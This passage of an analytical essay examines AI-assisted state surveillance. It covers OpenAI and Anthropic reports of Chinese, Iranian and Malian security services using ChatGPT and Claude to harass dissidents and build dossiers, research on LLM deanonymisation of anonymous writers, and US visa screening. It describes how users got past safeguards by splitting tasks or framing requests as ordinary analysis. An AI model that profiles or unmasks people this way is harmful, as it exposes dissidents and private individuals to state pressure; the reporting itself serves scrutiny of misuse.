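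People did much of the remaining work, including putting up the posters, impersonating the immigration officials, questioning the young woman and running the accounts. The published material does not show how many more people the programme would have needed without AI, or whether any team became smaller after adopting it.

The dates also limit how much of the programme AI can explain. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, so neither can have written the obituary or the earliest smears about Wang Dan, which date from 2023. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Lyngaas that OpenAI's report "clearly demonstrates" how China is using AI to enhance information operations. The report supports the claim that officials are using AI, but it is weak evidence that AI made the harassment more effective, because the older campaigns used many of the same tactics.

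### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The campaign provides the best test of whether the user had inside knowledge, although a head of government is an unusual target for quiet repression and most of the campaign took place in public.

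The draft plan called for negative comments about Takaichi and accusations that she leaned far right. Operators would pose as foreign residents of Japan and email politicians to complain about her position on immigration. They would also stir up anger about living costs and US tariffs, and spread favourable comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The report covered the same topics except Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also listed hashtags the operators had launched, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont".

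OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. In November a more natural Japanese version of the phrase appeared with the same images, and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video. The operators had probably noticed their awkward Japanese and corrected it.

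This match is more convincing than the one for the false obituary. A major news outlet had covered the rumour about Jie's death, but hardly anyone had seen the hashtag, so the user is unlikely to have come across it by chance. Assuming OpenAI describes the logs accurately, the user had access to real information about the campaign.

One X account also connects the attacks on Takaichi with the harassment of dissidents. It posted the hashtag five times on 19 November. Its only earlier activity was in January 2025, when it replied nine times to a single tweet by Li Ying, insulting Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders.

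The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, and the operators started it without ChatGPT's help within about two weeks. OpenAI's report doesn't identify what they used instead. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that they probably used Chinese models running on local machines. They also seem to have used at least one image generator, since one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons about Takaichi as AI-generated. But people could have written the plan and the short posts themselves without much difficulty.

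### Small audiences and possible withdrawals

Almost nobody saw the posts about Takaichi that OpenAI found. By 28 November none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The tweets typically got no likes, replies or reposts, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views. There were probably more posts at first, because the user recorded that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

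The wider programme did not do much better. In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. This is one of the more believable figures in the reports, since an officer has little reason to understate their unit's results.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues in the company's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that audience size is the wrong measure. Baker thinks it matters more that Chinese security services seem to treat this work as a routine function with permanent teams. That is a fair point about what the programme could do in future, but a large organisation can also spend years producing posts that nobody reads.

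Audience size is also misleading when the target is a single person. A smear against a prime minister has to reach voters, but a false obituary can do its damage even if only the dissident's parents see it, and a private message needs only one reader. The figure of 50,000 posts is therefore little help in judging how well the harassment worked.

The user claimed that the harassment sometimes did work. The status reports mentioned dissidents who had lost followers, become less active or given up entirely because of it, and others whose accounts had been removed by platforms. OpenAI thinks people should take these claims seriously, given the physical and psychological harassment that the user described. But it identifies no one who stopped posting as a result, and the officers may have taken credit for silencing people who were just tired of politics or had less time.

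The accounts that outsiders can check suggest otherwise. Li Ying, Hui Bo and the owner of the pro-Taiwan account all still had active accounts on X on 30 November 2025. They may be unusually determined, and Li and Hui were prominent enough for operators to impersonate them on Bluesky. Investigators would have much more trouble finding a person with a few hundred followers who gave up after a month of abuse.

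### China's denial and later cases

At a press conference on 27 February, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). The exchange does not appear in the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2026*. Her blanket denial doesn't explain how the user knew about the hashtag. In Tokyo, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the situation "threatens the very foundations of democracy", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China's all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances*.

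OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two related cases. One involved a group of accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying and for short comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write the insults, but it did extract usernames and format data for worksheets. The users again asked it to polish their work reports.

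If that assessment is right, officials can pay contractors to do some of the harassment. This makes its source harder to establish, because an investigator who traces an insult to a company still has to show who ordered it.

The other group used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not identify the institution. Besides producing propaganda and harassing dissidents, its users asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it.

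The posts from both groups attracted little attention. Much of their output was about American technology policy, and OpenAI believes that related accounts had also attacked the company with false claims about stolen user data. OpenAI therefore had a direct stake in this case, and it presents the findings as part of a contest between American and Chinese AI. It could not determine why these users chose an American model over a Chinese one, which left their requests on OpenAI's servers.

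## Surveillance files that security services built with Claude

The user in OpenAI's case mostly needed help with paperwork. Other people working for security services in China, Iran and Mali used Claude, a competing language model, to profile people or to build profiling software. Claude's American developer, Anthropic, found and banned them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July.

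Only Anthropic can see the conversations, so readers have to trust its account, as they do with OpenAI's report. It chose the cases it considered most notable and novel, so they don't show how common this work is. Anthropic also has a commercial dispute with China. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), it uses the same report to accuse seven Chinese laboratories of covertly extracting its models' abilities to train their own.

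Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* emphasises that none of the surveillance users had access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of their requests but not others.

### A religious-affairs desk in China

Anthropic banned a group of accounts that it believes belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. One operator apparently ran the operation as a religious affairs desk. The operator gave Claude material in several languages. Claude translated and summarised it, then drafted dossiers in Chinese that followed internal templates.

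The subjects included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and the Tibetan administration in exile. The desk also covered Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". Some of the people it profiled were private citizens, including one who taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The desk collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

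Each dossier had to cover the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and the target's *zhuāshǒu* (literally "grab handle"), meaning leverage that officials can exploit. Anthropic traces this use of the word to the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that deals with religious groups, minorities and Chinese communities abroad.

The Stasi looked for something similar when it recorded whether a suspect was greedy or talkative, but it could also send an informer to find out what a person kept private. The desk Anthropic describes worked largely from news and social media, so it could easily find a public scandal involving a church leader, but probably not a secret debt or a quarrel with a friend.

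Anthropic's boldest claim about labour is that this unit, which once had many teams of analysts, has shrunk to a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic makes the claim in the overview of its surveillance cases, and Axios and The Next Web repeated it. But in its detailed account of the case, Anthropic gives no number of analysts before or after the change and no count of dossiers, and says only that one operator used Claude to do the work of a team.

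The monthly figure also leaves it unclear what counted as an investigation. Even 2,000 a month would be about 90 every working day, which would give a single operator little more than five minutes for each. Either more people worked in the office than the detailed account suggests, or most of the investigations were short and hardly anyone checked them. In the second case, a false claim could easily stay in someone's file, as gossip did on the British blacklist cards.

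Chinese officials seem to want more capacity for this kind of work. AsiaNews' *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas* reports on an article published by the National Religious Affairs Administration, which describes a new computing centre at Southeast University that will use AI to find and ban religious ideas that differ from the party's. One aim is to ease a shortage of staff who monitor religion, according to PCH24.pl's *Chińskie władze wykorzystują AI do inwigilowania Kościoła. Działają też na Zachodzie* (2026).

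The university project is about online content rather than files on individuals. But if religious-affairs offices are short of staff, AI may do some work for them that nobody did before, and counting the analysts it replaced would then understate its effect.

Anthropic doesn't state how confident it is that the desk worked for the Chinese government. The targets matched the priorities of the bodies that manage religion, and the users appeared to be in China. One said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The operator told Claude to write from "China's standpoint". A private contractor with a government client might have done the same. PCH24.pl notes that Anthropic didn't attribute the work to any particular agency.

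### Municipal security offices and the ten names

Chinese officials call the suppression of unrest and dissent "stability maintenance". Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts that carried out three stability maintenance operations, which it links to city-level police and state security.

In one case, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to gather posts from websites, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The accounts it monitored included that of Li Ying, or "Teacher Li", whom the operators in OpenAI's case had also targeted.

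A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and civil-society groups abroad. The briefings described major human-rights organisations as hostile forces. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they look like scouting ahead of an operation. It doesn't report that the bureau sent anyone to the march or the events.

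The bureau then wrote up its method as an internal manual on using AI. The manual is better evidence of routine use than a set of conversations, because it suggests that more than one person was expected to use the method.

The third user obtained guidance from Claude that named ten private Chinese citizens as targets for "control" and sorted them into categories that determined what the police should do. One category was for people likely to take a grievance to the authorities, whom officers would intercept before they could do so. Other categories called for a coercive summons, which officials describe as a talk, or close monitoring of movements and communications. None of these measures requires a criminal charge, although a person who receives a summons knows the police are interested.

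Anthropic calls this user a police academy student in one place and a police academic in another. A student may have been doing coursework, and a researcher may have been testing what the model could do, but either could also have been preparing a real list for a police force. Anthropic describes the guidance as functional, but it doesn't report that any officer received it or that anything happened to the ten people.

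The work in all three operations resembles that of a junior analyst, who reads posts, decides which matter and fills in a template. Anthropic does not estimate how many analysts would otherwise have done it. In a similar Chinese case, which gives some idea of the amount of reading involved, someone used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. One person could read that many, so Claude probably saved hours of translation and drafting each day rather than replacing a whole department.

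Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran the news briefings. It says who it believes used the municipal accounts but gives no confidence level. It also found that two of the three operations shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, which is weak evidence of a connection because many customers can use the same exit.

### The Iranian system called Arman

Anthropic is more certain about Iran. It banned 16 accounts run by two units and has high confidence that both were associated with the country's paramilitary domestic security bodies. It also found evidence that the units carried out tasks for senior government officials.

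Both units fed information into Arman, a case-management system in which provincial offices add to central files. A person's file contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. It also had a tab labelled "action", but Anthropic doesn't report what officials entered there.

One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse the connections among accounts in 155,216 tweets. The analysis identified 39 accounts belonging to the opposition or to Iranians abroad, and the unit selected them for monitoring. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of AI helping to find targets as well as describe them.

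The organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That is more than the Stasi's yearly number of operational cases in the late 1980s, but a profile can take far less work than an operational case. The organisation also answers to senior officials, so it has reason to report a high number. Anthropic doesn't say which year the figure covers or how many profiles involved Claude, so the figure doesn't establish that AI increased the number of people under surveillance.

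The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Some of its tools linked anonymous or pseudonymous accounts to real people (deanonymisation). One did this for accounts on a messaging service, and another found the identity behind a phone number. The unit also built a Firefox browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times, and one member used it to collect identities from social networks in bulk.

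Another of its programs filed mass complaints against Telegram users. Chinese operators claimed to have used the same tactic on X against Hui Bo. Automating the complaints removes one of the more tedious jobs in such a campaign, and here the AI had to write the program only once.

Claude therefore replaced programmers in Qom and both programmers and analysts in the other unit. The two units shared no code or staff, but each used Claude to solve the same technical problems with Arman. Previously, a provincial office with a faulty system would presumably have had to hire a programmer or wait for someone at headquarters to fix it.

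The units also vetted candidates for official positions, which is the use of the files closest to quiet repression. A candidate rejected because of an entry in Arman might never learn of it, just as British building workers didn't know about their cards. Anthropic gives no example of someone who lost a post this way, and many governments vet senior appointments openly.

### Lakana 360 in Mali

One Claude subscriber built a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service of Mali, a country ruled by a military junta. The subscriber used Claude for most of the engineering. Anthropic believes the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, but does not say how confident it is.

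The platform, Lakana 360, covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and phone calls, and can infer that people have met in secret. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) reports that it can also recognise people by their voices if they switch SIM cards.

Lakana 360 flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. A VPN helped some ByLock users in Turkey stay off the government's list, but in Mali using one can draw the intelligence service's attention. Journalists and activists have good reason to use these tools, as do people who just want privacy.

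An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the consultant had the step that checks for an order removed from this part of the software. This also lets the intelligence service keep a request to itself, since a judge who had to approve it would know about it.

Anthropic is inconsistent about Claude's role in the dossiers. In the overview, it says Claude only designed the software, but in its account of the case, it says the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers. Most likely, Claude wrote the program and another model, running on the service's own computers, writes the dossiers. The ban cut the consultant off from Claude but left Lakana 360 running, because the platform doesn't depend on Anthropic's servers.

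The figure of 25 million describes the platform's reach, not the number of people, since one person may have several SIM cards. Anthropic doesn't say how many dossiers the service has requested. The limit may now be the number of officers available to read the dossiers and decide what to do.

How much labour the consultant saved depends on what Mali would have done otherwise. Building such a platform by hand would probably have taken a team of specialists, but governments can also buy surveillance software. S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean firm, seems to sell it. Anthropic reports that in June it banned an account it connects with S2T. The account was using Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. If Mali would otherwise have bought from such a firm, Claude may have mainly saved it money rather than staff.

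Suppliers can also expose their customers. Journalists learned of an earlier S2T product from a company brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The consultant avoided sharing the plans with a vendor or a team of engineers by working alone with Claude, but left a record with Anthropic, which published its findings.

### What happened to the people in the files

Anthropic doesn't identify anyone in the four cases who lost a job, a friend or their freedom because of a file. Its evidence comes mainly from what users asked Claude to do, which wouldn't show a conversation with someone's employer or a visit from the police. Anthropic does cite the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists. But abduction isn't quiet repression, and Anthropic doesn't connect any of these people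 to Lakana 360.

Another Chinese operation in the report did move from profiling people to contacting them directly. Its user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then had Claude look for Uyghurs and others in Syria who might be open to pressure, based on signs such as money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment. The user also noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the authorities could reach those relatives.

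The user offered people money for information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted the money, and it has low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The same user also planned a campaign to silence Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*. The plan combined mass complaints to platforms, fake accounts and efforts to portray the journalists as fronts for foreign interests. It resembles a Stasi plan for Zersetzung more closely than anything else in these cases, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone carried it out.

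Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change who governments target. Anthropic gives no cost or staffing figures to show that surveillance became cheaper or more efficient, but so many offices probably wouldn't have adopted Claude if it saved them nothing. Klein also said that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble. That limits what AI companies can achieve by themselves, though *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) urges them to act.

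The second part of Klein's claim fits the groups in these cases, most of which the same governments have pursued for decades. It may fit individuals less well. If a dossier costs almost nothing, an office can keep one on a college instructor as well as a cardinal. But the Stasi and the British blacklist also kept records on obscure people. To find out whether AI has led these offices to target a wider range of people, researchers would need an earlier list of targets from one of them, and Anthropic has published none.

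## Experiments on identifying anonymous writers with language models

Before the mayor's office in the invented example can pressure the teacher, it has to work out who writes the blog. The Iranian unit in Qom used Claude to build software for this kind of task, but Anthropic did not report how often the software named the right person. Researchers have measured how often language models name the right person by testing them on accounts whose owners the researchers already knew.

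### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

People often reveal personal details without stating them. Someone who complains about a particular road junction, for example, has probably revealed their home town. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal traits such as age, location and income from text. They concluded that models could do this on a scale not previously possible. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor developers' safety training prevented it.

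Age, town and income together rarely identify one person, so an investigator still has to match the profile to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could both build the profile and match it to a name. They compared the models with a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008. That method matched anonymous Netflix users to public profiles on a film website by comparing film titles, ratings and dates, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It can be used on a blog only if someone first turns the posts into a table.

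### Precision and recall

Suppose a system examines 100 anonymous accounts, names an owner for 50 of them, and gets 45 names right. Its precision, the share of its names that are correct, is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. Its recall, the share of all the owners it correctly named, is 45 out of 100, or 45 percent.

If the researchers set the system to answer only when its confidence score was higher, it might name 20 people, all correctly. Precision would rise to 100 percent, but recall would fall to 20 percent. A recall figure therefore means little without the precision figure.

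### Accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other details that directly identified them. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide its next step.

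The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 percent at 90 percent precision. It took minutes to do what the researchers say could take a human investigator hours. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who discussed careers in software, many of whom wrote about generic topics without mentioning employers or projects.

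In a larger test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Police who already suspected someone would also search in this direction, from a known person to their account. A model extracts clues from the text, software searches for the accounts with the most similar clues, and a model compares the closest candidates and rates its confidence.

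At 99 percent precision, this process found 45 percent of the people, although a second analysis in the paper gives 33 percent. The older method found 0.1 percent. That comparison favors the language models, because the older method was designed for film ratings and the researchers had to adapt it to attributes such as employers and programming languages.

A comparison using film discussions on Reddit was fairer because both methods started from the same table of films, ratings and dates. The researchers split the posts of each of 9,781 users into two profiles by discussion group, then tried to match them. At 99 percent precision, the older method matched none of the users and the language models matched 2.8 percent.

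At a setting where 90 percent of their matches were correct, the models matched the two profiles of only 8.5 percent of people. People who write more are much easier to match. The models matched 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both profiles, compared with 3 percent of those who had mentioned just one.

### Larger pools and missing people

Identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

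recall (in percent) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. If this trend held, recall would be 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million, but the researchers tested only far smaller pools.

Everyone in that test had a matching account in the pool, which real investigators can't count on. Suppose the police compare 10,000 anonymous accounts with a database that contains only 100 of the owners. If the system correctly identifies half of those owners but also names someone for 1 percent of the other 9,900 accounts, it produces 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones, so only about a third of its names are right.

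Lermen and colleagues also tried to link older and newer comments by another set of Reddit users, and calculated how accounts without a match would affect the results. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find at least 9 percent of the people who had one, with 90 percent of its proposed matches correct, by answering only when it was very confident.

The test was too small to establish that precision, which requires the system to wrongly name someone for only about one in a million accounts without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such accounts. If the error rate were a hundred times higher, fewer than one in ten of the names would be correct, yet the system could easily have made no mistakes on those 5,000 accounts.

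### Later experiments

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. They removed the names and asked 15 configurations of language models to identify the people. The five best configurations each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people, and two of the five used open-weight models.

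The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which guesses were right. For the six strongest configurations, between 18 and 45 percent of all suggested names were correct, compared with between 89 and 97 percent of those marked high-confidence. An official could use these ratings to discard most of the bad guesses without extra work.

The identification rate was much lower for real interviews. Anthropic had published 1,250 anonymous interviews about AI at work, and Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4 percent. They used a smaller model for this, and they may have been unable to verify some correct identifications. But people who link to their own websites on Reddit are easier to identify than most.

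In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose AI agents. Given only two film ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the older method.

They also selected 40 detailed search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. An agent identified ten of the people, and the researchers confirmed the matches against public evidence. Once a history is linked to a name, searches about illness, debt or a family crisis can go into that person's dossier and provide the kind of leverage the Chinese religious-affairs desk was looking for.

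### Writers a model already knows

Some models can recognise a writer without searching. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. The model saw one review at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and the reviews had never been public.

Success depended on how much of the person's writing was in the model's training data. From a single comment, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username, though not necessarily the real name, of 69 percent of Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Among people who rarely posted, the figure was about 2 percent, according to *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

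Writers have run informal tests. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts and even writing from high school. A less famous blogger, justismills, replies in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that current AI has no chance of doing the same for most people, including bloggers with small audiences. *claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same model identified two lesser-known bloggers from longer passages but failed to identify one of them from a much shorter passage.

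justismills also points out that, in at least one case, AI attributed the work of a similar writer to Piper. A well-known dissident could get the blame for anonymous criticism by someone else in the same way. The teacher is better protected from this kind of recognition if she has published little under her own name.

### Why developers may not be able to block it

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can prevent their models from being used to identify anonymous writers, because each step of the work looks harmless on its own. A recruiter might also ask a model to summarise a profile, search for similar ones and rank the results, so a company that sees only one of these requests has little reason to refuse it.

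*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) similarly reports that, during development, models typically refused only explicit requests to unmask an author. A user may not even need to ask for a name. In one test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was framed as ordinary analysis.

Telling models not to identify anyone partly protects anonymous writers. When Wen and Li did this, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

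In a LessWrong post about their research, *large scale online deanonymization with llms*, Lermen and colleagues instead call restricting access to the data the most effective short-term measure. Websites could limit bulk downloads and detect programs that copy large numbers of posts. This would make it harder to check thousands of accounts but would hardly protect the teacher, whose blog anyone can read.

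### Rewriting text to hide its author

Removing names from a text does little to protect its author. Wen and Li masked the names in the same sample of 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had originally identified. At least one model still identified 85 percent of them. A job, a project and a period of time can be enough to identify someone.

Having a language model rewrite the revealing passages protects anonymity better than standard name removal. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 interviews that an earlier attack had linked to particular people. A new attack identified between none and seven of the interviewees after rewriting, depending on the model used for the attack and the version of the defence, compared with 26 to 40 after standard name removal. The defence also worked with open-weight models, so a writer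 could use it without sending a draft to an AI company.

The rewritten interviews kept about three-quarters of the information the researchers measured. The missing quarter might be what matters for the teacher. Her post about the bus company is convincing because it contains details few people know, but those details also narrow down who could have written it. Rewriting future posts also leaves copies of her old ones unchanged.

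### From test accounts to a government's critics

None of these experiments tested people who were hiding from a government. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues avoided truly pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit. They acknowledge that their test accounts were probably easier to identify than average, since many of the owners had chosen to reveal who they were. A careful dissident might reveal less about themselves and never mention a job or a town.

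The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other accounts. Even if it does, precision would fall along with recall. If the agent had made the same 25 mistakes on the Hacker News accounts but correctly identified only 50 owners, a third of the names it gave would have been wrong.

A search agent may also find no public identity to match if the teacher has no professional profile and no website mentions her. Governments, however, have sources the researchers did not use, such as school staff lists, tax records and telephone registrations.

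Officials may also start with a short list, because only a few people could know about the bus contract. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision was 82 percent with 100 candidates and 90 percent with ten. A short list only helps if the writer is on it. If the mayor's office has overlooked the teacher, the right answer is "none of them", and an official who wants a name may settle for a colleague who seems to fit.

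A wrong match in an experiment only lowers a score, but a government that acts on 1,000 names at 90 percent precision puts about 100 people under pressure for something they did not write. That 10 percent error rate is close to the 9 percent of entries on Turkey's ByLock list that prosecutors admitted were false matches.

The wrong person will often be a plausible suspect, because the system looks for someone with a job, location and interests similar to the writer's. Wen and Li looked at cases where a model's searches had found the right person but the model gave a different answer. In 82 percent of them, it named another specific person. A colleague of the teacher who was named this way might lose a contract over something the teacher wrote. The mayor's office might only discover its mistake if new posts kept appearing on the blog.

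## Automated screening of visa holders and job applicants in the United States

A government that has identified the author of a post still needs a way to punish them. The US government can easily punish foreign students because the State Department can cancel their visas without a trial. In March 2025, officials said they would use AI to search students' social media for grounds to cancel visas. Court records show that officials did cancel visas over political speech, but they got most of their leads from a private website and had human analysts check them.

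### What officials said AI would do

Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (6 March 2025) gave the first account of the programme, "Catch and Revoke", citing unnamed senior officials. They described AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for signs of sympathy with terrorism after 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian armed group Hamas attacked Israel. A post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for cancelling a visa.

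Officials also planned to check news reports of demonstrations and lawsuits by Jewish students. They had already searched the records of 100,000 people in the student visa system for anyone who had lost a visa after an arrest or a suspension from school, and said they found no one. That check only needs two databases and a way to match them. Reading posts for sympathy with Hamas would need newer AI, and the officials did not name the software or say how often it made mistakes. EFF, a digital-rights group, also says the programme uses AI and other analytic tools, but that its full scope remains unclear.

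The programme's name appears in a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. Rubio told consular officers to use law-enforcement systems to monitor visa holders inside and outside the country, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. In a second cable, on 25 March, he required them to screen the social media of visa applicants and visa holders.

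### A private website's list

Both cables became evidence in a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. After a nine-day trial in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a federal judge in Massachusetts explained in detail how officials had found student protesters (Young, 2025). The findings of fact describe people doing this work and don't mention AI.

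In early March 2025, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch to review the student protesters listed on a website called Canary Mission. Since 2019, Hatch had run the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which normally studied criminal networks. He had never heard of the website or been asked to look into protests. The website listed more than 5,000 people. Its anonymous operators publish personal information about people who they believe promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.

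Some names came from another group's website and from HSI leaders. But Hatch agreed in testimony that at least 75 percent of the leads came from Canary Mission, according to *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling in a related case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The names he received included American citizens, who do not hold U.S. visas.

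The list was too long for the unit that would normally have handled it. Hatch testified that he couldn't tell his superiors that a small number of analysts would need six months to get through 5,000 names. HSI therefore moved analysts from counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade to a "Tiger Team". The team wrote 100 to 200 reports, covering fewer than 5 percent of the people it looked at.

The State Department reportedly plans to review all 55 million or more current visas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations*. At the pace Hatch described, a small team would need about 5,500 years to do this. A review on that scale has to be mostly automated, though much of it could be the older kind of check against arrest records.

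Canary Mission, however, had already done the most tedious work on the protesters by finding them, naming them and collecting what they had said. HSI could get this information from Canary Mission's website, whereas the Stasi had needed informers and the British blacklist had needed site managers willing to report on workers.

Relying on the list also put its operators' judgement into the government's files. Young found that in at least one case, a significant part of the evidence supporting the Canary Mission listing was Canary Mission's own article about the person. Analysts discarded most of the names, but their superiors approved action against almost everyone the analysts referred, so a later reviewer was unlikely to catch a weak case.

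### Rümeysa Öztürk's visa

In 2024 Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, near Boston, co-wrote an opinion piece that urged Tufts to disclose its investments and sell those with ties to Israel. In February 2025 Canary Mission posted a profile that accused her of anti-Israel activism.

HSI's report on Öztürk, dated 17 March, attached the profile, the opinion piece and an article about a student group that Tufts had suspended. HSI found no criminal history, and nothing in the article came from her. Her only link to the group was that an organisation she belonged to had supported the same proposals.

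The case reached the State Department on 21 March. Stuart Wilson, an official there, wrote that HSI had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity by Öztürk or of public statements supporting a terrorist organisation. He still recommended "silently" revoking her visa under the department's general discretion. John Armstrong, the department's most senior consular official, agreed the same day. Armstrong later testified that he had thought long and hard about the decision and had based it on her activities and associations, which he did not regard as speech.

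For four days the case looked like quiet repression, because the decision was secret and based on a file Öztürk had never seen. On 25 March plain-clothes agents arrested her on the street. A security camera recorded the arrest, and two days later Rubio defended the decision at a press conference.

Young concluded that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, meant to punish a few people publicly so that others with similar views would stop protesting. Unlike quiet repression, which hides the government's role, this method works only if people know about it.

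### The government's case

The officials who testified all denied that the government had a policy of deporting people for their ideas. Young accepted that nobody had set out to deport every pro-Palestinian noncitizen, but found that officials had deliberately singled out some of them for their speech.

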